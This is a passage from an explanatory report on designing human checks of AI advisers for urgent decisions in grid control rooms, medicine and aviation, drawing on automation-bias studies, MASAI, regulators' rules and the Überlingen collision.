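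The other numbers have to come from records and tests. The chance of error should be estimated separately for complete and incomplete cases, because the overall rate of 3% in the example describes neither group. The catch rate is harder to measure, since nobody counts the errors that operators miss unless the outcome later reveals them. The section on testing describes how to plant known errors to measure it.

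The rule uses averages, so if someone sets *p* or L too low, advice that could lead to a rare disaster can go unchecked. When an error could kill people and cannot be undone, an organisation may reasonably require a check even if it estimates that the check isn't worthwhile. It still has to make sure the operator has the time and evidence to check the advice properly.

### When there is little time

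In an urgent case, delay may account for most of the cost of a check. Suppose a late decision costs 100, the same as an uncaught error. If a check has a 1% chance of making the decision late, that risk adds 1 to the check's expected cost. The table shows how likely the advice must be to be wrong for a check to be worthwhile, if checks catch 60% of errors.

| Chance that the check makes the decision late | Cost of the check | Check if the chance of error is above |
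|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2 | 3.5% |
| 5% | 6 | 10.1% |
| 10% | 11 | 18.5% |

At a 1% chance of delay, checking is no longer justified for cases with complete data. At 10%, it isn't justified even for cases with a missing input, although one in eight of those recommendations is wrong. The organisation should then look for an alternative, such as a cautious default action or an adviser that withholds its advice.

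Operators who are busy with something else also need time to turn their attention to the decision. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated vehicles in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. In a control room with eight minutes left, that is a small loss. But designers of a collision-avoidance system expect the pilot to respond within about five seconds, which leaves no time for a check, so whether to follow such advice has to be decided before the flight.

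### Errors that the adviser and the operator share

A human check removes most of the adviser's errors only if the operator's mistakes are independent of the adviser's. Suppose the adviser is wrong 5% of the time and the operator misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, wrong advice gets past the operator in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases.

Now suppose that a fifth of the adviser's errors come from data that the operator cannot check, such as a stale reading that appears on every screen without its timestamp. These errors occur in 1% of all cases, and the operator misses every one. The other errors occur in 4% of cases, and the operator misses a tenth of them, or 0.4% of all cases. In total, wrong advice gets through in 1.4% of cases, nearly three times as often as in the first calculation.

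In general, the share of cases in which wrong advice gets through is

e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

where *e* is the adviser's error rate, *s* is the share of its errors that the operator has no means of seeing, and *m* is the share of the remaining errors that the operator misses. In the example, the operator's real catch rate is 72%, although a test that used only visible errors would put it at 90%.

Better training lowers *m* but does not reduce the shared errors. If training halved the operator's misses from 10% to 5%, the share of cases in which wrong advice gets through would fall from 1.4% to 1.2%. A second data source that exposed half of the shared errors would do more, cutting that share from 1.4% to 0.95%.

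Assigning a second operator to the same screens has the same weakness. If the second operator also misses a tenth of the visible errors, independently of the first, the visible errors that get through fall from 0.4% to 0.04% of cases. The shared errors stay at 1%, so adding a third or fourth operator would not bring the total below 1%.

### How much credit an alarm response gets

Process-safety engineers have long had to estimate how reliable human intervention is. In layer of protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry, they multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a tank would overfill once in ten years without safeguards. If an operator fails to respond to the high-level alarm one time in ten, and a separate automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred, the tank will spill 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 10,000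 years.

Risk analysts usually assume that a human response to an alarm will fail one time in ten. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a book from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, gives this as a planning value for a simple, well-documented action with a clear signal and ten minutes to respond. Many alarms originate in a plant's ordinary control system, and the international standard IEC 61511 lets analysts assume at most a tenfold reduction in risk from protection that runs on that system.

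An alarm response earns the credit only if the operator has a written response, training in it and enough time to complete it, and if the alarm is independent of whatever caused the problem. If the tank overfills because its level sensor is stuck at a low reading, an alarm on the same sensor will not sound and earns no credit. A spill then becomes ten times as likely, even if the shut-off has its own sensor. If the shut-off also uses the faulty sensor, the tank will spill every time the sensor sticks, which is once in ten years.

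In the checking rule, a tenfold credit corresponds to a catch rate of 90%. Designers who assume a higher rate for a human check on an AI adviser assume more than process engineers usually allow for responding to an alarm, which is a simpler task. An alarm directs the operator's attention to a problem and has a prepared response, but wrong advice comes without an alarm, so the operator has to notice the error by other means. The Eastmoor engineer would not qualify for the credit anyway, having only eight minutes and possibly no independent reading.

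The figure is a cautious planning convention, and a particular control room may do better or worse. It is a reasonable upper limit until someone has tested that room's operators with the adviser they will use.

### When people and AI do better together

The largest collection of evidence on decisions made by people and AI together suggests that a human check often fails to add accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how an AI system performed alone and how the two performed together.

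On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). These losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved a decision. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed an average gain, but far fewer experiments had studied them.

Which of the two was better alone also made a difference. When people were more accurate than the AI, adding the AI tended to produce a gain. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to produce a loss. Two of the experiments illustrate this:

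| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to rely on the AI. In the hotel experiment, people barely did better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

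The comparison is demanding, and it makes the combination look somewhat worse than it is, especially in small experiments. When both scores contain random error, the higher one tends to be too high because the researchers pick it after seeing the results. Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight, so a check that prevents one fatal mistake but causes three trivial ones would count as a loss.

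In the two examples, the people and the AI judged the same material. An operator who is less accurate than the adviser on average may still be more accurate when data are missing. Suppose an operator working alone is wrong 5% of the time, whatever inputs the adviser has. Over the month of 1,000 recommendations, the operator alone would make 50 errors and the adviser alone 30. If the operator decides the 100 incomplete cases and the adviser's advice stands in the other 900, the operator will make 5 errors and the adviser 18. The total of 23 is lower than either would make alone because each type of case goes to whichever of the two is more accurate on it. If the operator reviewed all 1,000 and overruled the adviser at will, there could easily be more than 30 errors.

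### MASAI: using an AI score to set the number of readers

The Swedish MASAI trial tested this kind of allocation in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists usually read each mammogram. An AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

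*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

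| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% cut in AusDoc's headline comes from the ratio of the two interval cancer rates, which is 0.88. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not show that interval cancers fell. It was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did, since the interval's upper limit corresponds to a rate 18% higher.

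Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and the number of cancers detected rose by 29%. If the whole reduction came from dropping the second reading, about 88% of examinations had a single reader.

Sensitivity can rise even if just as many cancers appear between screenings, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. From the published rates, screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the standard group and 6.4 with AI. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Roughly two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections, and some of those cancers might never have caused harm. But Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for cancers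 still confined to where they began, so detecting harmless cancers is less likely to account for all of the improvement.

MASAI is good evidence that an organisation can concentrate human attention on the riskier cases without a large loss of safety. It doesn't show that an organisation can remove the human check, because at least one radiologist read every examination. The AI in the trial both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

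Screening is easier than an urgent decision for several reasons. A radiologist who is unsure can look at the image for longer, and a suspicious finding leads to more tests before anybody treats the patient. The image is also normally complete, whereas an emergency adviser may have half of its inputs, and a missing input can make a dangerous case look safe. In the lactate example, an adviser that assumed a normal value estimated the patient's risk at 5.7%. Under a MASAI-style rule, that low score would have put the patient in the group with the least checking.

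For urgent decisions, the amount of human checking should not depend only on the adviser's risk score. Advice based on missing, stale or substituted inputs should be checked more, whatever the score. The principle of checking some advice more closely than the rest probably applies in a hospital ward or control room too, but the trial's error rates do not.

### What regulators and safety bodies require

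The grid, industrial plant, medicine and aviation all keep a person responsible for important decisions, but their rules treat the human check differently.

Under NERC's standards, transmission operators must act to keep their part of the grid reliable and must staff real-time positions with certified people. Using an AI adviser does not change these duties. If the Eastmoor recommendation is wrong, the control room cannot claim that the software made the decision. The section on assigning responsibility covers legal duties in more detail.

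For physical equipment more generally, CISA and ASD's ACSC take the firmest position on language models. They write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can produce plausible but false information. This statement does not address whether a model may advise an operator who then decides. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies accept AI recommendations if operators and engineers put them through an existing procedure for approving changes. Such a procedure suits a maintenance plan better than a decision due in eight minutes.

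They are more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved, and adding checkpoints where a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor brings in the operator. People remain responsible for physical safety in either case.

In American medicine, whether a human can check software's advice affects whether the software needs regulation. Decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on it. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet this criterion, because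 the professional is unlikely to have time for the review.

In one of the guidance's examples, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from factors such as blood pressure and smoking. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device under the agency's oversight. The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't forbid urgent advisers. But under it, the manufacturer of an urgent adviser cannot avoid regulation by saying that clinicians can check the advice when they have no time to do so.

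Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA moved its position on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still did not explain when a decision counts as time-critical. An alert that warns of a patient's deterioration several hours ahead could therefore be hard to classify.

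The FDA also recommends that the output identify missing, corrupted or unexpected input values for the professional. This recommendation applies to software whose developers want it to stay outside device regulation, so it doesn't directly cover AI advisers used for urgent decisions, whose operators need the information most.

In aviation, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI systems by their relation to the human user:

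- Level 0 gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to a decision.
- Level 1 supports a person's analysis or decision. The Eastmoor adviser would belong here.
- Level 2 takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

EASA (2026) proposed extending its technical guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. The proposal was open for comment until August 2026. The levels describe how a system and a person share the work, and a higher level isn't necessarily more dangerous. A Level 1 adviser can do as much harm as a Level 2 system if its user follows every recommendation.

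EASA states that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. EASA also says that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify everything it produces. If they rely on its output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. An organisation that claims the exemption should therefore have to show that its check is independent. The check in the earlier example would not pass, because a fifth of the errors came from data that the operator could not question.

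| Body | Who decides | Treatment of urgent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| NERC | Certified grid operators | The duty to act is the same with or without an adviser |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC | People remain responsible for physical safety | Limits on direct AI control without a person involved |
| FDA | The health professional | Software for time-critical decisions remains a regulated device |
| EASA | The person at Level 1, increasingly the system at Levels 2 and 3 | The human role must be realistic in abnormal conditions |

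The FDA's approach fits urgent advice best. When nobody has time to check a recommendation, the adviser has to be tested beforehand. A rule that merely requires a person to approve each recommendation may leave the same errors while making the system look safer.

### Überlingen and conflicting advisers

Operators may also receive conflicting advice from two sources. If they have to decide which to follow during the emergency, they may run out of time or choose differently from people they must coordinate with.

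On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller in Zurich had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions.

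Each source of advice would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it:

| Advice followed | Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow TCAS | Climbs | Descends | The aircraft separate |
| Both crews follow the controller | Descends | Stays level | The aircraft probably separate |
| The Tupolev follows the controller and the Boeing follows TCAS | Descends | Descends | Collision |

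The controller did not know that his order conflicted with the TCAS instructions, because he had no display of them. He was also handling two workstations alone, and maintenance had put part of his warning system out of service. He therefore had no reason to withdraw the order, and he repeated it more urgently after TCAS had told the Tupolev's crew to climb.

In their 2004 report, the German investigators found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. Other crews had learned to put TCAS first. Seventeen months before the accident, two Japanese airliners had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS, but the international rules were still unsettled when the Überlingen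 collision happened.

International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

A control room needs the same kind of rule for conflicting advice, for example when its own adviser recommends switching out the line near Eastmoor and the regional coordinator's software recommends keeping it in service. Either choice might be safe if everybody made the same one. The rule should specify which source prevails, and the neighbouring control rooms should know the rule too. It also needs an exception for bad data, so that a recommendation based on the 18:02 reading loses priority once the input tests have rejected that reading.

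## Designing the human check so that it catches errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Operators make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the adviser gave no alert. Requiring operators to compare every recommendation with a second source can prevent commission errors but not omission errors, because without an alert there is no recommendation to check.

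### Early experiments and simulator studies

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. In the experiment, which Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes in detail, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right.

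| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' total score but made them much worse on the events it got wrong. They underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%. Telling operators that an adviser is fallible is therefore not enough to make them check it.

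Some people who follow wrong advice never look at the other evidence, some look and discount it, and some look without taking it in. Putting the evidence on the screen mainly helps the first group.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as an AI adviser does when it recommends a switching action.

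Simulator studies with working professionals have had mixed results. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The aid helped when it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like those in the 2014 analysis can predict performance in complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that the expected trade-off did not appear among operators in a nuclear plant simulator. A control room should therefore measure its own operators' error rates rather than rely on rates measured in students.

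### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did.

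The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations that half of the doctors received. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the altered ones.

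However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so part of the difference is the benefit of good advice. The trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice did lower accuracy below baseline.

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

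| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But the system was simulated and its 30% error rate was high, so these figures may not apply to a product in daily use.

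*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports far less harm in a trial with pathologists. Adopting a wrong AI output made them less accurate in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). The rate was low partly because the AI made only 120 errors. About one in ten of those errors made a pathologist less accurate. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the rest, since they may have been wrong on some of those cases anyway.

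### Call screeners with a miscalculated risk score

Child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often departed from an AI adviser's scores when those scores were wrong. The screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. Because of a software fault, some of its database queries wrongly returned zero. A family with several earlier reports could therefore look like a family with none, and the errors made the score too low more often than too high.

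In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with scores recalculated from corrected data. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and only about 30% of the others. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score at the same rate.

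Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high, except in the top range. In that range, the tool marked calls as mandatory investigations, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Screeners investigated 66% of all calls with this label and 57% of the calls that were given it by mistake.

The screeners had information that the tool lacked, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. They also had more time, since a call took 25 to 35 minutes, including the paperwork (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). The Eastmoor engineer has eight minutes and may have no correct record to open.

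De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that experience deciding without a score might also have helped. Cheng and Chouldechova later found no evidence that screeners who had worked before the tool was introduced compensated for its errors better than newer ones. Their study included only 11 of the senior screeners, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

The study doesn't show that screeners recognised the errors. Calls with understated scores came from families with worse records than the scores implied, so a screener who ignored the scores completely would also have investigated these calls more often. The study also doesn't show that the decisions were right, because the corrected score is only a prediction. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county went on to provide services in more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.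 This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out every call that screeners closed. The researchers also couldn't vary the records, the time or the training, so they can't tell which of these mattered.

Scores in the middle of the range may also have little influence. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. An error that lowers a dangerous case's score from 19 to 12 may therefore remove a warning without leading caseworkers to think the case is safe.

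The overrides did not expose the fault. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, screeners did not know about it, and it affected scores until February 2019, two and a half years after the tool's introduction. Each screener saw one case at a time. An overseer who compared a sample of the tool's inputs with the county's records could have found the false zeros much sooner.

### Having the operator decide first

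An operator can record a decision before seeing the advice. This guards against both kinds of error, because the operator examines the case whether or not the adviser flags anything.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Across 736 answers, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

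Recording the first answer also lets researchers separate useful reliance from harmful reliance. When the doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 64% of the time. When the doctor had already written down the right answer and the model was wrong, the doctor kept that answer 65% of the time, well short of the 90% catch rate that process engineers allow for a simple alarm response.

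Every doctor in the study answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the study can't show whether that order helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors diagnosed better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but doctors using the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone. Deciding first takes as long as deciding without an adviser, so it can't be used for the most urgent decisions.

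### Explanations and lists of missing inputs

An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. The doctors in the dermatology study judged whether at least one cited source supported the model's answer, and their responses depended heavily on that judgement:

| Doctor's response | A source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 77% | 34% |
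| Rejected wrong advice after a right first answer | 35% | 92% |

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random. The wrong answers with convincing sources may therefore have been harder to recognise as wrong even without them. But a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, had a similar result. Systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

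An explanation is most useful when it points the operator to a fact they can check. An operator can read "Uses the Eastmoor reading from 18:02" in a few seconds and see the problem. A paragraph on why switching out the line should relieve the overload takes longer to read and would be just as persuasive if the reading were wrong.

Lists of inputs have a similar weakness. The Allegheny tool showed screeners only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have noticed the fault if they had seen the inputs, but might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. A warning about missing values would not have helped, because a false zero is not recorded as missing. To give a useful warning, the software must first distinguish "no earlier reports" from "no valid answer from the database".

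The check can also warn the operator when other AI models rate the advice poorly. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

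The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light may also work less well in practice. The researchers planted the errors, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Language models may share some mistakes that arise naturally, and if a case description leaves out the lactate result, none of them will have it.

### Asking for reasons and adding a second person

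Some organisations make operators justify their decisions, hoping they will check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested a related idea by making some airline pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

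The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there, so a written reason can be sincere but wrong. A safer check is to ask for something the operator can only get by looking, such as the far-end reading in megawatts. If operators have to give a reason only for overrides, accepting the advice is quicker, which gives those short of time the wrong incentive.

Adding a second person often helps less than expected. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events (omission errors) and to follow wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A second person helps more when they use a different source of information, for example by phoning the substation while the engineer studies the screen.

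### Planting known errors

People who search for something rare often miss it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for targets in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the scans contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into real scans and telling the screener afterwards that they were fictitious.

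An organisation can plant wrong recommendations in the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations a month, 18 of the 900 with complete inputs were wrong. Adding 30 planted errors would raise the share of wrong advice in that group from 2% to about 5%, and operators would have 30 more recommendations to check. Of the 100 recommendations with a missing input, 12% were already wrong, so operators who check only those get more practice at finding errors, and planting adds less.

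Somebody might act on an error planted as a test, so the software must reveal it before the action takes effect, and nobody should plant one during a real emergency. Operators may also start to dismiss strange recommendations as tests.

### Keeping the number of checks within the deadline

Operators check badly when they are given too much to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and the task was not urgent, but the time pressure is similar to that in a busy control room.

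Queueing theory helps set a limit. If checks arrive at random, take *t* minutes on average and vary widely in length, the chance that one finishes more than *D* minutes after its recommendation arrives is

e^(−D × (1 − ρ) / t)

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that checks take up. The table assumes an average check of three minutes and a deadline of eight.

| Checks an hour | Share of the operator's time | Average time from arrival to completion | Finished after the deadline |
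|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 4 minutes | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 26% |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 59% |

A quarter of the checks finish too late even when an operator spends only half of each hour on them. Storms make this worse because the recommendations arrive in bursts. A limit based on the average hour will therefore fail during storms, when it is most needed.

Organisations also need to measure how demanding the work feels. In a common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. An adviser does not necessarily reduce the load, and the students in the flight experiment found the task equally hard with and without the aid. The questionnaire doesn't measure whether operators catch errors, so organisations should also count the errors that operators miss.

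### A check that fits into eight minutes

For the Eastmoor decision, the costs might look like this. The times are invented, and each control room would have to measure its own.

| Design | Extra time | Can it expose wrong advice? | Can it expose a problem the adviser missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer decides first | 4 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| The display gives the age of each input | 5 seconds | Yes, if the time stamp is right | No |
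| The adviser gives a written explanation | 30 seconds | Sometimes, but it can also hide the error | Rarely |
| The engineer enters the far-end reading | 30 seconds | Yes | Only if the reading is also required when there is no advice |
| A colleague phones the substation | 2 minutes, in parallel | Yes | Only if somebody already has a reason to call |

The engineer could read the input's age, ask a colleague to phone and enter the far-end reading by about 18:14, five minutes before the deadline. Deciding first would leave about four minutes, but only if nothing else needed attention. On this evidence, the display and the phone call are better for an urgent recommendation, and deciding first suits slower work.

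Omission errors need a separate routine, because most of these designs work only when the adviser produces an output. A nurse could examine a few cases each shift that produced no alert. If one in 200 of these cases has a problem the adviser missed, a nurse who examines 20 a shift will find one about every ten shifts. If the rate is one in 30 among cases with a missing input, examining 20 of those a shift will find about two every three shifts. Checks of cases without alerts should therefore start with those that have incomplete data. But operators do not always act on good alerts either, as the dispatch trial in the next section shows.

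### Losing the skill to work without the adviser

All of these designs rely on an operator who can still judge the case, and there is now some evidence from medicine for Bainbridge's warning about fading skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had begun to use AI to find polyps during bowel examinations. It measured how often doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

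In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. They found adenomas in about 25% of the examinations with AI, also less than before the AI arrived. That suggests a change in patients or working conditions, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. A stronger study would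 assign doctors at random to work with or without AI for a year and then test all of them without it.

Bainbridge's remedy is regular work without the automation, but people lose the automation's help while they practise. Suppose an adviser raises detection by 4 percentage points and is unavailable in 10% of cases, and lost skill lowers detection in those cases by 6 points. Averaged over all cases, the loss is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points. If doctors turn the adviser off in 5% of cases to practise, they lose 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points, so practice is worthwhile if it preserves the skill. At 15% of cases, practice would lose as much detection as it saves. This calculation leaves out the value of skill when the adviser is running but wrong, which would justify more practice. The colonoscopy study does not show how much practice is enough.

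In live work, operators should practise without the adviser on routine cases with time to spare, and somebody should record the results as a measure of their unaided skill. They can practise for emergencies in a simulator, which takes up staff time but avoids the risk to patients or the grid. Some of these sessions should include a missing blood test or a substation that has stopped sending readings, because the adviser is most likely to hand the decision over to the operator when data are missing.

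## Testing the adviser and its operators together before use

A simulator also lets an organisation find out how operators respond to wrong advice before a real decision depends on it. Testing the software alone can't show this. In one emergency dispatch centre, an AI model detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, yet showing dispatchers its alerts made no clear difference to how many they recognised.

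### Five stages

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a sequence of tests for medical advisers, starting with past records, followed by a silent trial, early clinical use and a randomised trial. The table adds a simulator trial because emergencies may be too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that should stop the process |
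|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on past cases | How accurate and well calibrated the advice would have been | Whether live inputs arrive in time, or what operators do with the advice | The adviser does no better than current practice, or makes too many errors under a common pattern of missing inputs |
| Silent trial on live data | Which inputs are missing, how late the advice comes and how many alerts there would be | Whether operators decide better with the advice | Advice often comes after the last time to decide, or is much less accurate than in the retrospective test |
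| Simulator trial with operators | Whether operators catch wrong advice before the deadline | How often rare faults occur, or how people behave after months of use | Operators make more harmful decisions with the adviser than without it |
| Limited live use | Whether the adviser fits into real work, and how often operators override it | Whether the adviser caused any change in outcomes | The advice contributes to harm, or a serious fault goes unnoticed |
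| Randomised trial | Whether the adviser changes decisions or outcomes | How often rare failures occur, or whether other sites would get the same result | The adviser does harm or brings no worthwhile benefit |

The organisation should set the numerical limits before each stage begins. A team that has spent a year on an adviser can easily explain away a bad result if nobody wrote down beforehand what would count as one.

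### Replaying the data as they stood

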